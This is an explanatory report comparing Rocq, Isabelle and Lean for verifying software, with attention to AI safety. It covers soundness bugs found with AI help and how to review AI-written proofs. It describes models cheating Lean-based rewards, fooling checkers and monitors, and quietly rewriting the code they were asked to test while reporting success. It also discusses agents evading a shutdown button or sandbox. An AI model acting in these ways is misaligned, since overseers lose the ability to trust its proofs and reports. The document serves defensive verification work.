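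Faults have turned up in the trusted parts of CompCert. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly. In two other cases, the formal description of an instruction omitted the fact that it overwrote certain registers. Rocq couldn't catch these omissions because they were in the definitions that the theorem used.

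The best outside evidence for CompCert comes from a 2011 study in which the developers of Csmith, a generator of random C programs, tested 11 compilers. They found 325 bugs, with at least one in every compiler and 281 in GCC and LLVM, the main open-source compilers. In CompCert, they found six cases of wrong code from the front end, which was unverified at the time. They also found two cases where the formal model of PowerPC assembly lacked a limit on the size of a number, though the assembler caught the resulting errors. CompCert's main developer extended the verified part in response. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong code in the newer version and none of the optimisation bugs that the other compilers had.

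This is strong evidence that the proof prevented real bugs. But Csmith's programs didn't allocate memory dynamically, so the test left out a large part of what ordinary C programs do.

CompCert has since been used to compile software for critical equipment. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose engineers use it to compile generated C code for ARM processors. The engineers have Rocq recheck CompCert's proof whenever they build the compiler from source, and they avoid its unproved extensions. A safety project should do the same.

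The first verified version took about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years of work, spread over five years. The parts that Wang and colleagues ported now have about 149,000 lines. A new project can reuse all this work if it writes its software in C and its proofs in Rocq.

### What Rocq users have built around it

The Verified Software Toolchain (VST) helps with the undefined behaviour that CompCert's theorem doesn't cover. A user specifies what must hold before and after each C function runs, then proves in Rocq that the function meets this specification. VST's rules are proved sound for the same definition of C that CompCert uses, so a property proved with VST carries over to the assembly code.

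Researchers at Yale used CompCert's infrastructure for CertiKOS, a verified kernel that runs on several processor cores. They split the kernel into layers and proved each one correct using only the specification of the layer below. A team can then change how a lower layer works and keep the proofs above it, as long as that layer's specification stays the same.

Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, generates arithmetic code for elliptic-curve cryptography along with a Rocq proof that the code computes the right numbers. The Chrome browser runs this code through BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library. The proof does not cover the security of the encryption scheme. Anyone who compiles the generated C with GCC also has to trust GCC.

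**Iris and concurrency.** Two processor cores that take free pages of memory from the same list can give the same page to two different programs if both cores read the list before either updates it. One of those programs might be an AI agent's. Testers can easily miss this bug because it depends on timing.

Iris uses concurrent separation logic, which tracks ownership so that a proof doesn't have to try every possible order of events. There would be far too many to try. The rule for the list might be that it contains only unused pages and that whichever core holds its lock owns it. When a core takes the lock, the proof may assume the rule holds. The core can break the rule while working but must restore it before releasing the lock. The user can then check each core's code separately, and Iris's soundness theorem implies that the code also works when the cores run together.

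In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended this method to single steps inside a processor instruction and used it to verify xv6, 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Their theorem applies to the compiled file that the machine loads, so they don't have to trust a compiler. The theorem covers several cores, interrupts, disk transfers that run alongside the kernel, and power failures at any moment.

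The theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a listed set of errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this, because the theorem limits what may happen without requiring anything to happen. Kaashoek and Zeldovich run the system in an emulator to check that it does respond.

The sandbox is the more interesting part for AI safety. A user can run an unverified program inside it, and the proof still guarantees that the kernel stays intact and that the program can change files only through the open files it was given. But the proof doesn't rule out information leaks between processes, so a team that wanted to keep a model from reading secrets would need further guarantees.

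The work took 102 days, including the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. Claude Code agents did much of the writing, but people designed the overall approach and were heavily involved in the specifications. Their prompts came to about three times the length of the paper. The proof also assumes that memory operations are ordered more strictly than the RISC-V standard requires of a chip.

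### seL4 in Isabelle

seL4 is a microkernel. It handles memory, scheduling and messages between programs, and leaves file systems and most drivers to ordinary programs outside it. A small kernel means less code to verify, but it also means that the proof doesn't cover those other programs.

The developers of the seL4 microkernel used Isabelle to relate an abstract specification of what each system call should do, a more detailed design with data structures, and the C code. Their main result is refinement, which means that the specification allows anything the C code can do. They then proved security properties of the specification, for example that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. Because of refinement, these properties also hold for the C code, without a separate proof for thousands of lines of C.

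The original proof, from 2009, assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. For some processors, a later check compares the C code with the compiled machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Part of that check runs outside Isabelle. The main proofs also assume a single core, so the guarantee no longer applies if a team switches on more cores. The proofs don't cover timing either, so one program might still signal to another by slowing down shared hardware.

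The seL4 team estimated that the 2009 proof took about 20 person-years for a kernel of roughly 9,000 lines. About 11 of those went into the proof itself and the rest into reusable tools and libraries. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took only 102 days, but they had AI agents, Iris and an existing model of the processor, and their theorem doesn't cover confidentiality. The comparison suggests that such proofs now take much less work, but it can't show how much of the reduction is due to AI.

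According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, the developers have seen no bugs in the verified parts of seL4, but they still test the unverified parts and the assumptions that nobody can formalize.

### Has AWS really verified its hypervisor?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, so it has to keep one customer's machine from reading another's data. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that AWS's new Graviton5 servers include the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component with mathematically proven isolation.

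The use of Isabelle is well documented, though by the people who did the work, among them Paulson. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, December 2025) announced it to researchers and reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 in a 2026 conference abstract. AWS has published its general proof library, AutoCorrode, but has only said that it plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs, so outsiders have had to rely on its account of what the theorems state.

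The engine carries out every operation that touches a customer's data. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and how much memory to give them, but it must call the engine for those operations. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the old hypervisor did all this itself and was too complex to verify. AI safety projects could use the same design, with a small verified component and a large unverified program that can act only through it.

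AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and defined the meaning of that language in Isabelle. Each function has a contract. For instance, a virtual processor that tries to switch itself on must already be on, so the contract requires the engine to return a particular error code and leave everything else unchanged. The proofs also show that every call finishes without a runtime error.

Proving confidentiality requires a theorem about pairs of runs. For example, if two machines have the same public register but different private ones, an observer who sees only the public register can't tell them apart. If both then run a program that sets the public register to 1 when the private one is 0 and otherwise leaves it alone, the public registers may end up different, and the observer learns something about the private ones. AWS proved that no verified step of the engine makes two such machines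 distinguishable, apart from information that the engine may deliberately release. Such a proof covers only what the observer in the model can see, so it doesn't cover timing leaks if the model has no clock.

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. In December Mulligan wrote that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", but the later abstract by Chong and colleagues lists only the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility calls, and a subset of the code that handles memory and instruction faults. Device management over PCI and the handling of virtual interrupts are still to come. Device management over PCI matters for AI workloads because GPUs usually connect to a server that way. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions.

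AWS calls this the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but Columbia Engineering made a very similar claim in 2021 for SeKVM, a research hypervisor. AWS's narrower claim, that this is the first one deployed in a commercial cloud, is more consistent with Columbia's earlier claim.

According to Amazon Science, Isabelle's adjustable syntax let the team write Rust code inside specifications, and its code generator let them test the specification against the real engine. Isabelle could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. But for locks and other concurrency primitives, the team used Iris, a framework from Rocq, and Verus, a verifier for Rust.

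### Cedar, SampCert and SymCrypt in Lean

Lean's software projects are mostly smaller than a kernel. Several are in production, though the theorem isn't always about the code that runs.

Engineers wrote a Lean model of Cedar, Amazon's access-policy language, and proved, among other properties, that an explicit prohibition always overrides a permission. The service runs a separate Rust program, which they compare with the model on large numbers of generated requests. The theorems therefore hold for the model, and testing checks that the Rust program matches it. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), reports that the Lean work found four bugs that testing had missed.

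Those notes also contain a toy policy evaluator in the style of Cedar. With the names changed, it looks like this:

```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
inductive Verdict where
  | permit | forbid

def evaluate : List Verdict → Verdict
  | []              => .forbid
  | .forbid :: _    => .forbid
  | .permit :: rest => evaluate rest
```

The accompanying safety theorem is that any list containing a `forbid` evaluates to `forbid`. It is true and has a short proof, but it can't reveal that the evaluator also returns `forbid` for every other list and so never grants access. On a list with a single `permit`, for example, the function skips the `permit`, reaches the empty list and returns `forbid`.

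Returning `permit` for the empty list would be worse, because a user not mentioned in any policy would get access. A correct evaluator returns `permit` only if the list contains at least one `permit` and no `forbid`. Trying to prove that some list evaluates to `permit` would have exposed the mistake. The error is harmless in a lecture and isn't evidence against Cedar itself, but a safety team could easily make the same mistake when writing rules for what an agent must not do.

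SampCert provides verified samplers for two common kinds of noise used in differential privacy, which protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics. The guarantee depends on the exact distribution of the noise, so a slightly wrong sampler can leak information without crashing. Lean FRO says SampCert is deployed in AWS Clean Rooms, a service for analysing data from several organisations together. The proofs rely heavily on probability theory, so Mathlib was an advantage. They don't establish how much noise is enough for a particular dataset.

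**From Rust to Lean.** For SymCrypt, Microsoft uses the Aeneas translator. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how this works in its own projects:

1. A tool called Charon reduces the Rust program to a small intermediate language.
2. Aeneas turns each function into a Lean function without pointers or memory. A Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that returns a new array.
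3. The Lean function's result records whether the original would succeed, stop with an error or run forever.
4. Engineers state what the function should compute and prove it in Lean.

The second step works because Rust's compiler already prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. This makes the proofs much simpler, since nobody has to reason about pointers. Memory safety therefore comes from Rust rather than from the Lean proof, and code marked `unsafe` needs other tools.

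Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work, reports several difficulties. When it did these projects, Aeneas couldn't translate calls to outside libraries or certain generic functions. Its engineers sometimes rewrote the mathematical core of a function as a simpler Rust program and verified that instead. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewritten one, so clients have reason to ask which version will be verified. The engineers also lost time because Aeneas, Mathlib and other libraries needed different versions of Lean. They estimate that a typical pilot, often covering a single function or small module, takes two engineers four to eight weeks.

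According to Lean FRO, Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 on using this route to verify production algorithms in SymCrypt. This is a stronger result than a proof about a separate model because the Lean code is translated from the Rust source, but it covers particular algorithms rather than the whole library. The translation also doesn't capture how long the code takes to run on a machine, so the proof can't rule out an attack that recovers a key by measuring that time.

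Lean offers less support than Rocq for verifying concurrent software. Iris-Lean, its version of Iris, has been in development since August 2022 and is still unfinished. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say they have recently ported their whole xv6 development to Lean, which suggests that the gap is closing. For now, a team that wants Iris's documentation, examples and experienced users will find them in Rocq.

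### Where the proofs about lean-zip stop

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte gives back the original.

The theorem is useful but, on its own, weaker than it sounds. A program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. Other proofs in the project deal with parts of the compression format.

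*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent looked for faults in the verified code, with 48 hand-made attack files and more than 105 million test runs over about 19 hours. The author had first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified.

The agent found two faults. The first was in the archive reader, for which the project had no theorems. A malformed archive could make the program run out of memory and stop. The second was a buffer overflow, a fault that lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses, so it also affected programs unrelated to lean-zip. The author reported it, and a proposed fix followed.

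The agent found no memory faults in the Lean code of lean-zip. This is only partly due to the proofs, because Lean prevents most such faults in any program. Even the unverified archive reader had none of its own. The tests mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, so they provide less evidence about whether the output was always correct, which the proofs were meant to establish.

For a safety project, the runtime fault is the more worrying of the two. A team that notices a module has no theorems can write some, but it can't fix the runtime by proving more about its own program. An attacker trying to escape a verified sandbox would probably start with the unverified code around it, and capable AI systems make that code easier to search for flaws.

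### Comparing the routes

The three systems differ mainly in what a team can write, whether the proofs cover concurrency, and what the team must trust after finishing the proof.

| Route | Source language | Concurrency | Path to machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq: VST and CompCert | C | CompCert's main theorem is for sequential programs | Verified as far as assembly |
| Rocq: the xv6 proof, with Iris | Compiled C and assembly | Several cores, interrupts and devices | The proof is about the binary itself |
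| Isabelle: seL4 | C | Main proofs assume one core | Separate check on some processors |
| Isabelle: Nitro | Restricted Rust | Locks verified with Iris and Verus | Trusted Rust compiler |
| Lean: Aeneas | Safe Rust | Each function becomes a sequential Lean function | Trusted translator and Rust compiler |
| Lean: programs such as lean-zip | Lean | Not covered by the theorem above | Trusted Lean compiler, runtime and C compiler |

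Many safety projects shouldn't verify a kernel themselves. A team that needs a strong sandbox can run its software on seL4, a kernel already verified in Isabelle, without learning Isabelle, if it uses a configuration that the proofs cover. The choice of proof assistant matters when the team has to extend the proof or verify something new.

For existing C code, Rocq is the natural choice because VST and CompCert share one definition of the language. Rocq is also the natural choice for software that runs on several cores with shared memory, where Iris has been used the most. A team designing a new gatekeeper in Rust that cares most about confidentiality could start from AutoCorrode in Isabelle. Lean suits a policy engine or a cryptographic routine in safe Rust, particularly if the specification needs mathematics from Mathlib.

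Teams can also combine systems, as AWS did, but no kernel checks that a lock's specification in Iris means the same as its specification in Isabelle. Somebody has to compare the two by hand, and a mistake in that comparison would make the combined system unsafe even though both proofs are valid.

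## Can a proof be trusted when an AI wrote it?

A kernel checks AI-written and human-written proofs in the same way, so an AI-written proof can be just as trustworthy. But AI systems have become good at finding faults in proof assistants. In 2026 they helped people prove False, a statement that should have no proof, in both Rocq and Lean. Everything follows from False, so an agent with such a proof could "verify" that any system is safe.

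A false result can get through in three ways:

- The kernel has a soundness bug and accepts an invalid proof.
- The kernel works, but the program around it reports success for a proof that the kernel never properly checked.
- The proof is valid, but the statement doesn't say what its author meant.

The Lean manual divides proof attempts into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model that is only trying to finish a task may still exploit a bug if its developers trained it by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, because that also rewards proofs that exploit bugs.

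### Protected theorems and recheckable proofs

Suppose a kernel has a rule that derives B from a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A. If a bug means the kernel doesn't check that the two copies of A match, it will accept a proof of some other statement in place of the proof of A and still derive B.

In Isabelle, only the kernel's rules can create theorems, and a theorem produced by a faulty rule looks like any other. Isabelle normally stores no proof to inspect, so the only way to find the damage is to rerun the development in a corrected version. In Lean and Rocq, the same error makes the kernel accept a bad proof term, but a different program can still read that term and reject it. People call this the de Bruijn criterion, after the creator of AUTOMATH. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which explains the choice of proof terms for a teaching system, describes the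 final check as a clean second opinion and adds that neither design is automatically sound.

The systems also differ in how much work the kernel does. When a Lean user declares a data type such as lists, the kernel checks the declaration and generates the matching induction principle. Isabelle/HOL builds such types outside the kernel, from simpler definitions that the kernel already accepts. If the code that builds them has a bug, the construction normally just fails.

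This difference mattered in July, when a bug in Lean's handling of data types led to a false proof about a famous conjecture. Paulson discussed the bug in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another tomorrow.

### What independent checkers add

Lean has the widest choice of independent checkers. In June, Lean (2026) listed its official kernel, written in C++, alongside nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust and lean4lean in Lean. A public "arena" hosts these and other checkers, and anyone can submit a new one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* is a guide to writing one.

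Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, a proof checker for Lean, partly to prove things about it. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), it can check all of Mathlib but takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel, which the developers fixed.

A second checker is very good protection against accidents, because both programs would have to accept the same mistaken step. It is weaker protection against a deliberate attack, since one proof can exploit a different bug in each program. It also helps only if the checkers are different. Carneiro ported lean4lean's treatment of data types from the official kernel and copied the July bug with it.

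Rocq includes a separate program, `rocqchk`, that rechecks compiled files, but it shares much of its code with the kernel. The MetaRocq project has formalized Rocq's logic in Rocq and proved a type checker correct for a large part of it. The proof has to assume that computation in the logic always ends because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency. MetaRocq also leaves out some of Rocq's features, so it can't yet recheck every Rocq development.

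Isabelle can record proof terms if a user asks for them. Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf formalized Isabelle's core logic in 2021 and verified a checker for these terms. They called the checker inefficient, so a large project shouldn't plan on using it for every proof.

### How Comparator and nanoda work together

Comparator is Lean's tool for checking a proof from someone the user doesn't trust, and the Manifund proposal plans to use it for AI-written proofs. Lean's *Comparator* page describes these steps:

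1. The team writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator builds the challenge and the proposed solution in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles it.
3. It exports both to a data format that holds definitions and proofs but nothing that can run.
4. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both files and that every definition behind the statement matches.
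5. It checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel again and, if the team switches this option on, through nanoda too.

If an agent changes `g a / q` to `g a * q` in the quantilizer bound and proves the altered version, Comparator will report that the statements differ. But if the mistake was already in the team's challenge file, it will accept the proof.

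With nanoda switched on, a false proof has to get past both kernels. The example configuration leaves it off, so a team has to remember to change the setting. (The Lean manual describes Comparator as using only the official kernel, but that is out of date.)

Comparator's guarantee also depends on the computer that runs it. The team must not have compiled the solution on that computer before the check, since the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. An agent compiles its files constantly while it works, so the final check should run on a machine that the agent has never used. The team must also trust the sandbox and everything the challenge file imports.

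Some challenges ask the agent to supply a definition as well as a proof. For example, a team might ask an agent to define a proposition `Answer` as true or false and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The agent could define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Comparator would accept it, so according to Lean, a further reviewer must always examine such definitions. A safety team would have the same problem if it asked an agent to define "safe" and then prove a design safe.

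### Soundness bugs found in 2026

Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean. With expert help, the model found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, but its hints for Rocq were better.

In July 2026, AI-assisted work exposed two soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean's notes for that version (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug didn't affect Comparator.

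The other bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody knows whether it is true. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" with no `sorry` in it. Comparator and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account, which describes two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types, such as trees whose nodes hold lists of trees. The old version of nanoda made that check but had a different bug, and the proof used both. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

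On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers proposed a fix an hour later. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), dated the same day, advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

More bugs followed in August. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list three soundness faults, one of which could also get past Comparator unless the user added a checker such as nanoda. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe how nanoda handled each, and the table adds the Collatz bug for comparison.

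| Fault in Lean | Fixed | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on nested data types (Collatz) | 28 July | The current version lacks this bug, but an older one accepted the "disproof" because of another |
| Equality check whose answer depended on earlier checks | 21 August | Rejected both known exploits |
| Test for propositions that let malformed terms through | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
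| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | 21 August | Not affected |

Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have caught the malformed terms that nanoda missed. So a team with a very important theorem has reason to use both checkers.

The equality fault came from a flaw that Lean users had long considered harmless: Lean may accept x = y and y = z but reject x = z. The kernel stored the results of past equality checks in a way that filled in x = z automatically, so what it accepted depended on the order of the checks. Selsam's report showed that this could lead to a proof of False.

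Lean's developers have since added further protection. The kernel now rechecks the induction principles it generates and limits the size of the numbers it computes. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, an arithmetic library whose older versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. Joachim Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models translates data types into simpler forms and checks those, which is closer to Isabelle's approach. The tool caught both known exploits of the equality fault.

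According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, Selsam's three bugs matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, because ordinary source code can't trigger them. This is somewhat reassuring for a team whose agents write ordinary definitions and tactic proofs. But agents can also write Lean code that changes how Lean processes a file. The team could forbid such code in AI-written files and search for it automatically before each final check.

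### Why bug counts are a poor ranking

The number of soundness bugs reported in each prover mostly reflects how hard people looked, so it is a poor basis for ranking them. Stérin's experiment produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, and Lean's release notes list eight soundness faults, in or close to the kernel, that the developers fixed between 22 July and 21 August. But Rocq got better hints in Stérin's experiment, and OpenAI later used its internal models on Lean. None of these searches covered Isabelle, so the lack of reported bugs there is no evidence that its kernel has fewer.

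The counts also mix very different faults. Hulin's bug gave an attacker nothing new, whereas the Collatz bug defeated the procedure that Lean recommends for untrusted proofs. Reporting habits differ as well. Agda's developers have a public label for proofs of False, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (Quinn Dougherty and Max, 2026) counted 74 closed and nine open issues under it. A project without such a list would appear to have fewer bugs even if it were no safer. And finding a bug makes a system more trustworthy once the developers have fixed it.

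A safety team would learn more by asking whether ordinary code can trigger a fault, whether another checker would catch it, and how quickly the developers fix it. Lean's developers fixed faults quickly in July and August. Lean also has more independent checkers than Rocq or Isabelle, but in two of the four cases in the table, some version of nanoda, one of those checkers, accepted a false proof.

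### When the program around the kernel is at fault

Some invalid AI-written proofs have been accepted without any kernel bug. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss recalled that some proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover V2 paper were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search tactic failed, Lean could fill the gap with `sorry` without giving a warning. The axiom report would have revealed this immediately.

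An axiom report isn't always enough. Voss also described how, in 2023, Jannis Limperg used Lean's programming features to create a proof of False that the report didn't flag. He believes this inspired lean4checker, which rechecks the stored proofs with the kernel. The Lean manual recommends running lean4checker automatically whenever a project changes, but the tool doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the stored files.

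In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows a proof a few lines long that Lean accepted. The company had found the fault behind it while using GPT-5.6 for code review. One of Lean's text-handling functions gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition did. Lean lets users prove a fact by running compiled code and trusting the answer, so the two answers together produced a contradiction.

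Trusting compiled code adds an axiom, and the axiom report listed it, so the kernel wasn't at fault. External checkers can't check proofs that rely on compiled code because they don't have Lean's compiler. A project that needs independent checks should ban such proofs from the start, including those that use compiled code through a tactic such as `bv_decide`.

Isabelle also had a fault outside its kernel in 2025, so protected theorems don't remove the need for a clean final build. These are the main checks to run in each system before anyone relies on a result:

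| Check | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List axioms or unproved gaps | `#print axioms` | `Print Assumptions` | `thm_oracles`, for gaps and results from outside tools |
| Check the finished files again | lean4checker | `rocqchk` | Rebuild everything from source |
| Use a different checker | nanoda, lean4lean | MetaRocq, for part of the logic | Verified proof-term checker, for small developments |
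| Compare the statement with a trusted copy | Comparator | A trusted file that restates the theorem | A trusted file that restates the theorem |

For the last row, a Rocq or Isabelle team can keep its definitions in a file that the agent can't edit. A person then writes a short final file that states the theorem with those definitions and cites the agent's result as its proof. The final build fails if the agent proved something that doesn't imply the theorem. The reviewer must also check that nothing the final file imports has changed the notation.

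### Would experts notice a false proof?

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Max, who co-wrote *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, bets $256 that a flawed AI-generated proof will appear within a year, pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, bets against it.

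Max expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean because it gives a clear signal of success, and such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its soundness bugs on purpose or found some when a model was cheating in training. A model that learned to fool both Lean and the systems that monitor it could probably fool many people too.

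Thomas agrees that models will cheat and that Lean still has undiscovered bugs. But he thinks a false proof would be hard to hide once people became suspicious. The exported proof contains no code that can run, so experts can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it. In the Collatz case, for example, printing the bad data type as ordinary source code and recompiling it produces an error. Subversive code also has to use a few distinctive features of Lean, which a text search can often find.

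Thomas's argument is persuasive about bugs in Lean itself, though he worries about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. It is less persuasive about wrong statements, and he admits that his analysis of them is light. A safety team also can't count on the attention a famous conjecture would attract, because few people would spend 48 hours on a lemma about one company's access controls.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

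*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* warns that formal work can be as sloppy as any other AI output. When they wrote it, Dougherty and Max couldn't think of a case where an obscure proof of False had helped a model mislead anyone, but they expected this to become more likely. Wrong formal statements are already common. Sosso and colleagues found errors in half the specifications in one benchmark, and the port of CompCert to Lean contained 1,091 empty statements.

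One danger is a definition that makes the theorem trivial. Suppose a team proves that its translation from Python to Lean preserves what a program does, but the theorem assumes that the program finishes. The team can't use that theorem to rule out a program that runs forever.

The proof may also be about a different program from the one the team meant to verify. Dougherty and Max asked an early version of Gemini to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program, tested its own version and reported success. Similarly, an agent verifying complicated software could simplify the code first, which might remove the bug the team wanted to find. To guard against this, Max and his colleagues compared the formal model of GossipSub, a messaging protocol, with the real Go implementation on many inputs, much as Amazon's engineers do with Cedar.

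The team also has to decide how much of the world to describe. A theorem about a reactor's control program might need assumptions about the compiler, the chip and how the reactor's temperature changes. Adding them makes the theorem more informative, but it also makes the statement longer and gives people more to review.

In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that checking the statement of a well-known conjecture is much easier than checking that of an arbitrary lemma from a new paper. Many people have studied the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. A theorem about a new kind of overseer is like the arbitrary lemma. Even a careful referee with a cooperative author may find it hard to confirm that its formal and informal versions match. Max and Thomas recommend treating new definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

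### A review routine for any system

Suppose a team wants to prove that its agent stops when an overseer presses a button. An AI system drafts this statement and proves it:

$$\forall r\;\forall t\;\bigl(\mathrm{pressed}(r,t) \rightarrow \exists t' \ge t\;\;\mathrm{halted}(r,t')\bigr)$$

It means that in every run r, if the button is pressed at time t, the agent is halted at some time t′ no earlier than t. The review can start before the proof is finished, and it works the same way in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle.

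A reviewer needs to read every definition the statement uses, including library conventions such as the value of x/0. Here, the reviewer looks up `pressed` and learns that it means the signal reached the agent's controller, not that the overseer pushed the button.

**Look for bad agents that satisfy the statement.** There are at least three in this case. One cuts the wire to the button, so `pressed` is never true. Another waits a million steps before it halts. A third halts for one step and then carries on. The team can rule out all three with a stronger statement:

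$$\forall r\;\forall t\;\bigl(\mathrm{tried}(r,t) \rightarrow \forall t' \ge t+10\;\;\mathrm{halted}(r,t')\bigr)$$

The agent must now halt within ten steps of the overseer trying to press the button, and stay halted, whether or not the signal arrives. An agent that talks the overseer out of trying would still meet this requirement. The team can work on a separate theorem about manipulation or say plainly that the result doesn't cover it.

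The team should prove that each of the three bad agents violates the new statement, and that some useful agent satisfies it in a model where the overseer sometimes tries to press the button. Without the second proof, the statement might be true only because nobody ever tries to press the button, or because the only agents that satisfy it never do anything. An AI system can write these proofs, but a person should choose the example agents. If somebody later changes a definition by mistake, one of the proofs will probably break.

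**The team should test the definitions against the real system.** Nitpick, Quickcheck, Plausible and QuickChick can search for small counterexamples. For software, the team should also run the formal model and the actual program on the same random inputs. In the button example, engineers could cut the wire on a test machine and see whether the model predicts what happens.

**A colleague can check the formal statement by translating it back into English.** The colleague, who hasn't seen the original English claim, reads only the formal files and writes down what they mean. If the result is "the agent halts at some point after the signal arrives", the team will see how far that is from what it wanted. A second AI system can do this too, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, so it shouldn't be the only reader.

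Before the final check, the team stores the reviewed statement and its definitions where the agent can't change them. It then runs the checks for its proof assistant on a clean machine with current versions of every tool. If the agent says it needs a different definition to finish the proof, it may be right, since proof attempts often expose real mistakes. The team should then review the new definition from the beginning, including the examples of bad agents.

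## Can a finished development be moved to another system?

In 2026, one expert directing AI agents moved the core of CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. So it is now possible to move even a very large development. But a port is a new development, and somebody has to check that its definitions and statements still match the original's. In the CompCert port, this checking and the repairs it led to used more than twice as many tokens as the main round of proofs.

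### What has to change

A Lean team that wants to use Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's Isabelle theorems about decision processes can keep Isabelle's encoding of a decision process and turn the locale into a Lean structure, so the logic isn't the main difficulty. Moving a development into Isabelle is harder. An Isabelle team would have to redesign CertRL's dependent encoding before translating anything.

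Differences between the libraries cause more work. The Isabelle theorems are about Isabelle's real numbers, integrals and probability distributions, but the Lean team needs theorems about Mathlib's versions so that it can combine them with its other results. Somebody has to match each Isabelle definition with one in Mathlib and check that the two agree, including in odd cases such as division by zero.

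The proofs don't carry over line by line either. A step in an Isabelle proof may be a call to Metis with two lemmas, and Lean has neither Metis nor lemmas with those names. A translator must either reproduce the low-level steps behind the call or find a new proof. Wang and colleagues recall that even moving Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 took extensive manual repairs after a program did part of the translation.

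### Copying the low-level steps

Symbolic translators, which don't use a language model, copy the steps that one system's kernel has accepted into another system. This is easiest when both systems have nearly the same logic. OpenTheory, for example, is an exchange format for systems based on higher-order logic. In 2006, Obua and Skalberg brought theories from HOL4, a relative of Isabelle, into Isabelle/HOL by replaying each basic inference.

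Dedukti also handles systems with different logics. It is a logical framework, a language for writing down the rules of many logics. Each proof assistant needs one translator into Dedukti and one out of it, so ten systems need twenty translators, compared with ninety for translating directly between every pair.

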